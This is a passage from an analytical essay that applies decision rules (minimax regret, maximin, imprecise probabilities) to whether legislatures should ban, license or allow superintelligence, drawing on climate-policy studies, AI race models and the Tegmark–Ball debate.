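Economists have applied minimax regret to climate policy, another long-term problem with disputed models and possible disasters. The review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites a 2012 study by Iverson that covered uncertainty about the climate's sensitivity, the damage from warming, and the relative importance of growth and the environment. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposes the rule as a way to choose a policy without deciding how much weight to give each climate model.

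*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) extends this work by the same three economists. It combines six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, to give 42 possible states. A discount rate determines how quickly future costs lose weight compared with present ones, and economists disagree about it partly for ethical reasons. The paper compares 43 policies, made up of the best policy for each state and a policy of doing nothing about emissions. A policy's regret in a given state is how much more it costs than the best policy for that state, counting both emissions cuts and climate damage.

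| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Minimax-regret choice (2% discount rate) | 0.273 |
| Best policy for a 1% rate and the most sensitive climate model | 0.526 |
| Best policy for a 7% rate and the least sensitive climate model | 13.467 |
| No emissions cuts | 44.201 |

These figures come from the study's middle estimates of costs and damage. Doing too much was a fairly cheap mistake compared with doing too little, which could be very expensive. The economists repeated the calculation for nine combinations of costs and damage, and the minimax regret policy was based on a 2% rate every time. In seven of the nine, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C whichever of the six models was right.

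The selected policies take strong action on emissions but fall far short of a ban. Under them, the temperature peaks between 118 and 149 years after the start, so net emissions continue for more than a century. Governments can cut emissions by any amount, and much of the damage builds up gradually, so the climate problem resembles the case in which minimax regret permits partial use. DeCanio and colleagues present minimax regret as a way to handle deep uncertainty without the "extreme conservatism" of worst-case reasoning. Anyone citing their work as a precedent for banning superintelligence would have to explain why AI is different, and the most obvious explanation is the threshold argument.

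The study also avoids the problem that Chernoff raised. Its list already includes the best feasible policy for each of the 42 states, so adding another feasible policy cannot change the regret of those already listed. A legislature comparing Allow, Licence and Ban cannot be sure of this, because somebody may later think of a policy that does better than all three in one of the states.

DeCanio and colleagues suggest that minimax regret could help people with conflicting values agree. If each group believes in a different state of the world, the rule minimizes the largest loss that any group would expect given its own belief. The rule might likewise appeal to a legislature divided between people who fear extinction and people who fear missing out on cures. But each group would have to accept that the other's state is possible, and many participants in the AI debate do not.

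Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that there is no justification for assuming one of the six climate models is correct. They add that the studies are too optimistic if warming could exceed every model's forecast, and that including a possibility outside those models would have made the studies more realistic. Manski's *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that future emissions without new policies, the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming are also highly uncertain. It also criticises using total world output to measure welfare, because this ignores how income is distributed.

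Even so, climate economists had much more evidence than anyone has for AI. For the same emissions, the most sensitive of the six models predicts only about 1.6 times as much warming as the least sensitive. Estimates of p are much further apart, and anyone who calculates regrets for an AI ban has to rely on judgement for both the states and the payoffs.

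## Counting the dangers of the ban itself, including rivals who ignore it

Maximin and minimax regret both favoured a ban in the original payoff table, which assumes that a ban cannot itself lead to disaster. If it can, avoiding the worst case may require avoiding the ban too.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, raised this objection against precaution in general. He criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Every step, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and "everything in between". The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, his shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a country that abandons nuclear power for fear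 of an accident and may then burn more coal, which is also dangerous.

The equivalent danger of an AI ban is that some other disaster arrives and people lack the capability that would have stopped it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks every path carries risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence, and he expects the threat to humanity from other new technologies to grow. Superintelligence that shared human aims might help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

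The table below adds a "rescue state", in which the capability is safe and would have averted another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Licence scores −300 there because testing delays the system, which then averts most but not all of the disaster.

| Option | Harmless state | Catastrophic state | Rescue state | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1000 | 100 | −1000 | 1000 |
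| Licence | 60 | −400 | −300 | −400 | 400 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | 1100 |

Under maximin, Allow and Ban now tie, and Licence is best. Licence is also best under minimax regret, but Allow ranks above Ban, because a mistaken ban in the rescue state brings a loss of 1000 and gives up a benefit of 100.

Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against maximin if Allow and Ban are the only options. A middle option can break the tie, but only if both disasters can vary in severity. If both would mean extinction, Licence's worst payoff is also −1000, because inspectors may miss the dangerous system or delay the rescuer too long, and all three options tie under maximin. Under minimax regret, Allow would win with a largest regret of 1000, against 1100 for both Ban and Licence, but nobody should base a policy on so small a gap between invented numbers.

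### Precaution on both sides

Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) studied maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. He concluded that people must apply precaution equally to the protective measure and the activity it restricts, and must be able to compare outcomes well enough to say which is worst. That comparison is difficult for AI, because the tie in the table depends on treating two very different disasters as equally bad. Hansson also found that the result depends on which scenarios count as possible, which is hard to decide in a principled way.

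His last conclusion is that framing matters, because a series of choices that are each cautious may be incautious together. In an example from Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, giving antibiotics to one surgical patient is a sensible precaution against infection, but giving them to all such patients may breed resistant bacteria. Similarly, a legislature might ban AI that designs pathogens in one bill and AI that finds software flaws in another, considering only the worst that each capability could do. Together, the two bans might leave the country less able to defend itself against diseases and hackers from abroad.

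Hansson also gave an example in which maximin and minimax regret lead to different conclusions about what precaution requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells it. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover without help or die despite the treatment. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

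| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Minimax regret favours treating the lake, while maximin favours leaving it alone. Hansson considered leaving it alone the precautionary choice, because the treatment could produce the worst outcome in the table. Maximin can likewise reject any safeguard that has drawbacks and may fail, such as a ban that a rival may ignore. If the safeguard fails, people suffer both the disaster and the safeguard's drawbacks.

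### Replies to the objection

Defenders of precaution say that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replied that the paralysis argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations mention only serious threats, and in many past cases the dangers were far from equal. Steel examined supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation or taken small, easily reversible steps, such as requiring warning labels on products containing saccharin. His findings are good evidence for modest precautions but less relevant to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would be much broader than a warning label and probably harder to undo.

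Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, treats the strong principle as a rule that firms must show their products to be safe. This avoids paralysis because a firm that meets the burden can go ahead, but such a rule is closer to a licensing requirement than to a ban.

Steel agrees that the objection has an answer but rejects several popular ones. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies doesn't help if the dangers of the precaution meet the same standard. Decision makers also can't consider only the danger a measure is meant to prevent, because they have no good reason to ignore a serious side effect. Some philosophers argue that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to do good. Steel replies that enacting a regulation is itself an action, so a government that bans something would be responsible for causing any harm that follows.

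His own answer has two requirements. A version of the principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends, and if several precautions pass this test, regulators should take the cheapest. To apply these requirements, regulators choose a safety target and look for the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

If the target is to avoid any loss greater than 500, only Licence meets it in the three-state table, so Steel's principle recommends Licence. If the target is to avoid any loss greater than 100, no option meets it, and regulators have to raise the standard of evidence until one of the dangerous states drops out of the table. The principle then recommends Ban if the rescue state drops out first, and Allow if the catastrophic state does. To defend a ban this way, someone must therefore show that the evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe is stronger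 than the evidence that it would prevent a different catastrophe.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, give a second reply that also depends on the standard of evidence. They consider Manson's objection that any precaution might itself cause a catastrophe, and compare it to a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as insurance against eternal punishment, but for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason. Turner and Hartzell answer that Manson's objection defeats only a precautionary principle that the bare possibility of catastrophe can trigger, not one that requires some evidence.

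They warn that this answer limits the principle, because the more evidence it requires, the less it applies to the cases of scientific uncertainty it was meant for. Supporters of a ban need a standard of evidence that admits the catastrophic state but excludes the rescue state. They can't exclude the rescue state by calling pandemics far-fetched, because pandemics have happened many times, whereas superintelligence has never killed anyone. They could more plausibly doubt that the forbidden system would have stopped a pandemic, or argue that permitted systems would do so.

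### Is extinction worse than any delay?

The third reply accepts the rescue state but denies that its loss is as large. David Tan, an economist who models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), takes this view in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Tan writes that delay only postpones or forgoes gains, a finite and recoverable loss, while deploying too early could ruin everyone.

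The result depends on the sizes of the losses. With the other payoffs unchanged, maximin again selects Ban if the ban's loss in the rescue state is below 400, and minimax regret does so if it is below 300. Both rules also select Ban if the AI catastrophe is made ten times worse, because Ban then has the best worst-case payoff of the three options (−1000) and the smallest maximum regret (1100). The reply works if the disaster that AI would have prevented is a recession or an ordinary epidemic, but not if that disaster is also extinction.

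Delay also has costs that the people who bear them can never recover. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching it if the probability x of killing everyone satisfies

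(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

which means x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These figures measure only the life expectancy of people who already exist, so they do not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom wrote in an online discussion that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. His paper also cites his earlier work, which showed that very long delays can be best for someone who counts future generations, if the delays lower the risk to humanity's survival. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström, who fears an AI apocalypse within his own lifetime, rejects the case for speed altogether and calls it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

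The 97% figure also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. His argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one.

Even without these replies, a ban can still be justified if the rescue state is doubtful enough. Under weighted minimax regret, Ban still wins if the rescue state's degree of membership is below about 0.36 and the other two states have full membership. Under the expected-value rule, when the rescue state has zero probability, Ban beats Licence if the probability of the catastrophic state is above 13%. Each percentage point of probability for the rescue state raises that threshold by about 1.4 points, so a 10% probability raises it to 27%.

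The acceptable risk also depends on who is choosing. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the dangers of building AGI against the dangers humanity faces without it, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk. If such actors can act alone, a cautious majority cannot protect itself just by holding back.

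### One state acting alone

So far, Ban has meant a ban that everyone obeys, but a legislature can bind only the developers under its jurisdiction. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 online essay, uses minimax regret to argue that no state should stop while its rivals might continue.

According to the essay, agreements between rivals usually last because cheating would cost each side the benefits of future cooperation. But the race to superintelligence may have an end. At some level of capability, the leader could improve so quickly that its rivals would have to give up, and it would no longer need their cooperation. A rival might also reach that level in secret, since dangerous research can look like ordinary or safety research until it succeeds.

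The essay then compares the regret each choice could bring. A state that pauses while its rival secretly wins is permanently subordinate. A state that cheats and gets caught faces sanctions or military strikes, which the essay treats as a limited loss, smaller than the value of winning. Because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a rival will cheat, the essay argues that the state should minimise its largest regret, which means cheating rather than pausing.

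The essay's argument doesn't establish that pausing is "robustly dominated", because pausing does better than cheating if the rival keeps its word and would have caught the cheating. The essay also assumes that the winner gets something worth having. A commenter replied that the AIs might be the only winners, leaving the cheater dead or powerless along with everyone else, and that a pause could give people time to reduce this danger. The essayist conceded that this makes the prize a lottery, but answered that states still couldn't verify a pause, and that a pause would leave the race to the most reckless.

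The next table includes the commenter's point. A state must choose between racing and adopting its own ban. It doesn't know whether its rival will stop, or whether anyone can control superintelligence. Winning alone is worth 100, an even race is worth 0, and losing to a rival that controls superintelligence is worth −300.

| Option | Controllable, rival stops | Controllable, rival races | Uncontrollable, rival stops | Uncontrollable, rival races |
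|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Ban alone | 0 | −300 | 0 | −1000 |

If superintelligence is certain to be controllable, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival is certain to race, racing is at least as good as the ban whether or not superintelligence is controllable. The ban helps prevent a catastrophe only if superintelligence is uncontrollable and the rival would also have stopped. The essay leaves out this possibility, and including it reverses the result. The largest regret is 1000 for racing and 300 for the ban, so minimax regret supports a ban even by a single state. The essay's conclusion would hold only if subordination to the rival were worse than a catastrophe that destroys both countries.

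Maximin is less helpful because the worst payoff is −1000 for both options, so it ranks them equally. If the ban also costs the state some income before the catastrophe, the ban's worst payoff falls below −1000 and maximin favours racing, just as it favoured leaving the lake alone.

Under the expected-value rule, the case for a ban depends heavily on what the rival does. If the rival is certain to stop, the ban is better once the probability that superintelligence is uncontrollable exceeds 9.1%, the same break-even point between Allow and Ban as before. That threshold rises to 29% if the rival is as likely to race as to stop, and to 74% if the rival is 90% likely to race. A legislator who is asked to support a national ban therefore needs to estimate how likely other countries are to race, as well as how likely superintelligence is to be uncontrollable.

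### Why a bigger catastrophe may not slow the race

One might expect that if the catastrophe is bad enough, both sides will hold back. Tan's model, first released in December 2025, shows how this can fail. Two states compete to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss each state suffers if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. In the simplest version, the loser gets no share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are

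First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state goes first or second, because a disaster harms everyone whoever causes it. The term therefore cancels out when a state compares the two options, and the state prefers to go first as soon as V is above I/π, however large D is. If it considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself, it would wait until V was above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it.

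Suppose that the system has an 80% chance of being safe, that deployment costs 10, and that a catastrophe causes each state a loss of 1000. Racing begins when V reaches 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile for the state only when V is above 262.5. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the second figure rises to 2,512.5 and the first stays at 12.5, so the suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner acting for both states would count both losses and deploy only if V was above 512.5, even in the milder case.

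Overconfidence adds to the incentive to go first. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it expects an extra gain from going first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example, the premium is 50 for a state that puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if the system were worth nothing. A larger D would increase the premium.

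The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Tan compares moving first with moving second and leaves out the case in which neither side moves. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race has begun, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. The two models are compatible, because fear of a shared catastrophe can keep both sides from starting a race but gives neither a reason to drop out once each is sure the other will continue.

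### A verified global ban

If every country obeys a ban and can see the others obeying it, there is no longer a possibility that a rival races. The choice is then the original one between Allow and Ban, in which both maximin and minimax regret favour the ban. The rescue state, however, is more dangerous under a global ban than under a national one. If one country gives up a capability that turns out to be needed against a pandemic, another may still have it, but under a global ban no country does. Widening a ban therefore can't reduce both dangers, since it lowers the risk from rivals but increases the harm if the banned capability turns out to be needed.

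Verification is the other difficulty. The commenter on the anti-pause essay suggested restricting advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The essayist replied that the danger depends on what a system can do rather than how much computing power it used, so a better algorithm could cross the threshold under any cap on computing. Tan thinks good monitoring would calm the race while both sides are far from success, but could speed it up near the end, when the slower side sees that it is about to lose. The model's remedy is to combine monitoring with a treaty that shares the benefits. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 49% of the benefits to prevent a race to deploy prematurely. A leading power seems unlikely to promise that much, and its rival seems unlikely to trust such a promise.

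Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated many of these dangers in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, published by Shapira. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and defended its statement calling for a prohibition. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the statement.

Ball's first concern was that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want, such as one that solves mathematics and speeds up science without threatening anyone. He also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that work, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. He most fears tyranny, in which a small group controls AI and a large underclass has little power over its own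 life. He thinks many regulatory schemes, including licensing, would make this more likely. If so, the licence, like the ban, could lead to disaster. If that disaster were scored at −1000, all three options in the three-state table would have the same worst payoff, and maximin again couldn't choose between them.

Ball said it would be "a really big cost" for the United States to slow down while others did not. He considers Chinese dominance a bad outcome, but not his nightmare.

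Tegmark answered that most of AI's benefits don't require superintelligence. Controllable tools can help discover drugs, and self-driving cars could soon save more than a million lives a year, so he said waiting 20 years for safe superintelligence would sacrifice little. If he is right, the rescue state, in which superintelligence averts some other disaster, is a weak objection to a narrow ban, because the permitted tools would avert most such disasters. The objection would still have force for the patients Bostrom describes if only superintelligence could cure them.

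He also denied that a ban means losing to China. He distinguished the race for economic and military dominance, which countries win by building tools they can control, from a "suicide race" to release superintelligence that nobody can control. He argued that China's leaders value control and would not let a company build something that could overthrow them. As evidence, he said that Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials of this danger in 2023 and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The timing fits his account but doesn't show that the warning caused the rules. His argument also requires China's leaders to believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable. If they come to think that their own engineers can control it and the Americans can't, Tan's saviour premium gives them a reason to hurry.

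The two men were closer on policy than their positions suggest. Tegmark said that the law need not define superintelligence and could require companies to show independent experts that a system's harms are acceptably small, as drug companies do. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime. They disagreed more deeply about probability. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% if superintelligence goes unregulated, and Ball puts the chance that AI seizes power and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. On the original payoffs, Tegmark would choose a ban and Ball would choose free permission if each maximized expected value, so neither needs maximin or minimax regret to defend his position.

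## Using ranges of probability instead of none

Tegmark and Ball each have a probability that settles the question for them. A legislator who trusts neither figure may still be fairly sure that p is between 1% and 30%. Maximin doesn't use that knowledge, and the expected-value rule requires a single probability, which the legislator doesn't have. A middle option is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. In the two-state payoff table, that set is a range for p.

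### What a range can express

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn a ball from the first urn a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. Nobody knows anything about the mix in the second. A person who has to give a single probability of drawing black will probably say 50% for both urns, and a bet on black is then equally good with either urn under the expected-value rule. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, and Hill thinks they may be right to. In his medical version, two patients each have a two-thirds chance of an illness that calls for invasive treatment, but the tests agree about one patient and contradict each other about the other. A doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient.

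A set of probabilities can record the difference, with exactly 50% for the first urn and 0–100% for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as a difference between the balance of evidence, which favours neither colour, and its weight, which is very large for the first urn and zero for the second. A wide range can also come from conflicting rather than scarce evidence, as when two reliable witnesses contradict each other, and this may explain some of the spread in estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

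We can picture the set as a committee whose members each hold one of the probabilities. The person believes whatever the whole committee agrees on and suspends judgement about the rest. With a range of 1–30%, the members agree that catastrophe is less likely than not, but disagree about whether a licence is better than a ban. Suspending judgement between the two is different from thinking them equally good. If they were exactly equal, raising the licence's benefit from 60 to 61 would make the licence better, but the committee would still disagree after that change.

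Ranges can come from precise judgements too. Suppose an adviser puts a 60% chance on developers building superintelligence within twenty years, and a 50% chance on nobody knowing how to control it by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 30%. But they may not be, since a company that expects to keep control has more reason to build. Without knowing how the two are related, the adviser can say only that the chance of both is at least 10% (60% + 50% − 100%) and at most 50%.

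The widest range, 0–100%, doesn't change in response to any evidence short of proof. If new evidence triples the odds of catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration with the Hugging Face break-in, a range of 1–30% becomes about 3–56%, but a range of 0–100% stays the same. This is because, for every probability in between, some member of the committee started at a lower one that the evidence raises to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. Anyone who defends a ban from complete ignorance could therefore never learn enough, short of proof, to lift it.

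### Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

Each option now has a range of expected values instead of one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for comparing these ranges:

- **Gamma-maximin**, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.
- **E-admissibility**, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set.
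- **Maximality**, associated with the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.
- **The Hurwicz rule**, applied earlier to outcomes, can also be applied to expected values. It gives a weight a to an option's lowest expected value and 1 − a to its highest.

If the set contains only one probability, all of these rules reduce to the expected-value rule. If the set runs from 0 to 100%, gamma-maximin gives the same answers as ordinary maximin in the payoff table.

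Minimax regret also works with a range. The midpoint rule covers only two options, so with three we have to compare each option's expected value with the best one at every p in the range. For a range of 1–30%, the figures are:

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 89 | −230 | 230 |
| Licence | 55.4 | −78 | 78 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 89 |

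Gamma-maximin picks Ban because its lowest expected value across the range is 0, compared with −78 and −230 for the other options. Minimax regret picks Licence, though the midpoint rule favoured a ban over free permission for the same range. E-admissibility and maximality both allow all three options, because each is best in some part of the range.

For a range of 2–10%, the expert medians for 2100, a ban does much worse:

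| Option | Expected value at 2% | Expected value at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 78 | −10 | 24 |
| Licence | 50.8 | 14 | 27.2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 78 |

Gamma-maximin now picks Licence, and minimax regret picks Allow by a small margin. Both permissive rules exclude Ban, because Licence has a higher expected value than Ban at every probability in the range.

The next table adds the Hurwicz rule and the much wider range of 0–70% from the 2023 survey.

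| Rule | 2–10% | 1–30% | 0–70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Licence | Ban | Ban |
| Minimax regret | Allow | Licence | Ban |
| E-admissibility | Allow or Licence | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Allow or Licence | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Hurwicz rule bans if a is above | Never | 0.42 | 0.19 |

For 1–30%, the Hurwicz scores are 89 − 319a for Allow, 55.4 − 133.4a for Licence and 0 for Ban, where a is the weight on the pessimistic end of the range. Ban wins once a passes 55.4/133.4, or about 0.42. Since Allow and Licence both get worse at a constant rate as p rises, a weight of 0.42 is equivalent to assuming that p is 42% of the way up the range, or about 13%. A legislator who weights the two ends equally therefore acts as if p were 15.5% and votes for the ban, while one who leans slightly towards the optimistic end, with a weight of 0.4, votes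 for the licence.

### Permitted but seldom required

On the original payoffs, the permissive rules allow a ban whenever the top of the range is above about 13%. They require one only when the bottom is above that figure, and none of the ranges drawn from surveys comes near that. So when the range is wide, both the ban and the licence are usually permissible. A sponsor who says "nobody knows how likely this is, so we must prohibit it" can claim only that prohibition is permissible, and an opponent cannot call it irrational.

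The result changes if the catastrophe is ten times worse. Ban is then best at any probability above about 1.5%, so every rule in the table selects Ban for a range of 2–10%. A range of 1–30% still leaves Licence open, since it is worth 19.4 at the bottom of the range, but rules out Allow, which is worth less than Ban throughout. A legislator with that range can decisively reject Allow but has no decisive argument for choosing between Ban and Licence.

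Levi allowed people to choose among the permitted options using further conditions that depend on their values. For example, a cautious legislator could use maximin. With the original payoffs and a range of 1–30%, this selects Ban, but with 2–10% it selects Licence, because Ban is no longer permitted. Used this way, maximin cannot select a ban that is worse than some other option at every credible probability.

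Gamma-maximin does require a ban for a range of 1–30%, but only the upper bound matters, because Allow and Licence both have their lowest expected values there. The rule therefore requires a ban for 0–14% as well as for 12–14%. Raising the upper bound from 13% to 14% can change the policy, so advocates who use this rule have to defend their highest figure in particular.

The case for the ban also depends on its guaranteed value of 0. If we bring back the rescue state, in which the forbidden AI would have averted another disaster, Ban's lowest expected value falls by 10 for each percentage point added to the upper bound on that state's probability, while Licence's falls by 3.6. With p still at most 30%, gamma-maximin switches from Ban to Licence once that upper bound passes about 12%.

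### How permissive should a rule be?

E-admissibility and maximality agree in the tables above, but not always. Suppose delays reduce the licence's benefit in the harmless state to 30 instead of 60. The licence is then better than a ban if p is below about 7% and better than free permission if p is above about 10%, so it is never the best of the three. With a range of 1–30%, E-admissibility therefore excludes it, while maximality keeps it because neither rival is better across the whole range.

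E-admissibility excludes the weaker licence because no probability supports it. That seems sensible, but the rule would permit the licence if either of the other options were missing, so no comparison between two options explains the exclusion. Mogensen (2019) counts this against the rule in *Maximal cluelessness*. He also cites an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability of black fits both preferences, since the first requires it to be below a third and the second requires it to be above a third. Mogensen argues that maximality can accommodate both preferences and E-admissibility cannot.

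He finds gamma-maximin far too restrictive, because it requires people to act as if the lowest expected value of each option were correct. He says such pessimism may be rationally permitted but surely isn't required. About maximality, he concludes only that he knows of no rule that is better overall, so nobody can rule it out. He applies maximality to charity. Bed nets that prevent malaria also affect population growth, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction, in directions that are hard to establish. Under some credible probabilities, a charity that grants wishes to sick children may do more good in the long run, so maximality permits donating to either. The same problem applies to efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because there is little evidence that they work.

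A pause in AI development raises the same difficulty. It might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early, when AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for research on them to help, or it might restrain only careful developers while reckless ones continue. Someone who weighs these possibilities might only be able to say that the chance of a pause reducing the risk of catastrophe is between 45% and 65%. If the potential benefit and harm are equally large, maximality permits this person to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing.

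That seems to waste information, since most of the range is above 50%. Maximality gives the same result for 45–65% as for 5–95%, and a person who thought the odds were exactly even could also choose any of the three options. The rule seems to reduce the range to its two ends, either of which can prevent a decision.

A defender can answer that the information still matters when new evidence arrives. Evidence slightly more than 1.2 times as likely if a pause helps as if it doesn't would lift the whole 45–65% range above 50%, and maximality would then require support for the pause. Doing the same for the 5–95% range would take evidence more than 19 times as likely. Much weaker evidence could therefore settle the decision under the narrower range, even though both ranges permit the same options today.

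Using the midpoint, 55%, would give an answer that depends on how someone has broken the question down. When each of Tokson's three chances ran from 20% to 80%, the range for their product had a midpoint of 26%. Taking the midpoint of each chance first gives 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%. With the original payoffs, 26% supports a ban and 12.5% supports a licence.

The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a more general version of this remedy in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper. He suggested weighting the credible probabilities by how plausible each one is, combining them into a single probability, and then using the expected-value rule. Mogensen agreed that maximality gives some of the unfavourable probabilities "too much of a say". A legislator who has evidence for particular weights should use them. Without such evidence, the weights are as arbitrary as a single probability chosen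 directly, and the choice of weights may decide the policy.

### Turning down a sure gain

Some philosophers think rational people always have precise probabilities. Elga (2010) argues for this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, on the grounds that there is no acceptable rule for acting on a range of probabilities. His opening example seems to count against the view. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that the next object is toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%, but Elga argues that it should still be some precise number.

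His argument uses two bets on a statement H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Someone explains the whole arrangement in advance, then offers Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of H ranges from 10% to 80%, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Considered separately, each bet is optional under maximality and E-admissibility, so a person may turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5.

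A legislature could do the same with two bills. One funds defences against rogue AI, and is worth 15 in the catastrophic state and −10 in the harmless one. The other subsidises AI development, and is worth −10 in the catastrophic state and 15 in the harmless one. Passing both gains 5 in either state, whatever the value of p, so members who reject each bill as too uncertain give up that gain.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The midpoint rule would work, but it values a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and it is odd that evidence which can't support a precise probability should support a precise price. Another proposal is that acting narrows a person's range, so someone who rejects Bet A becomes more confident of H and then accepts Bet B. Elga objects that putting on a raincoat is no evidence of rain. Similarly, voting for a ban gives a legislator no reason to think AI is more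 dangerous.

A third proposal is to judge whole sequences of choices as well as single ones, so that rejecting both bets is irrational even though rejecting either one alone is not. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from Bet B whether or not Bet A came first, so the same choices should be rational in both cases. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends ranges against Elga and argues that people who hold them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Unlike Elga's bettor, a legislature can also combine the two bills in one package. Passing the package is better than rejecting it in every state, so maximality forbids rejecting it.

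Gamma-maximin avoids the trap without a package, as Chandler and others pointed out. A follower of the rule who has accepted Bet A will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone might be worth −$5. Someone who has rejected Bet A will also reject Bet B and end up with nothing, so anyone who foresees these choices accepts Bet A. In his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument fails against the rule, but added that the rule has the odd consequence of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

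### Paying not to know

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, with a precise probability, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. If p is 10%, the best option in the payoff table is Licence, with an expected value of 14. If a free study revealed the true state, legislators would allow a harmless capability and ban a catastrophic one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0, or 90. A less informative study would raise the expected value by less, or not at all, but no study could lower it.

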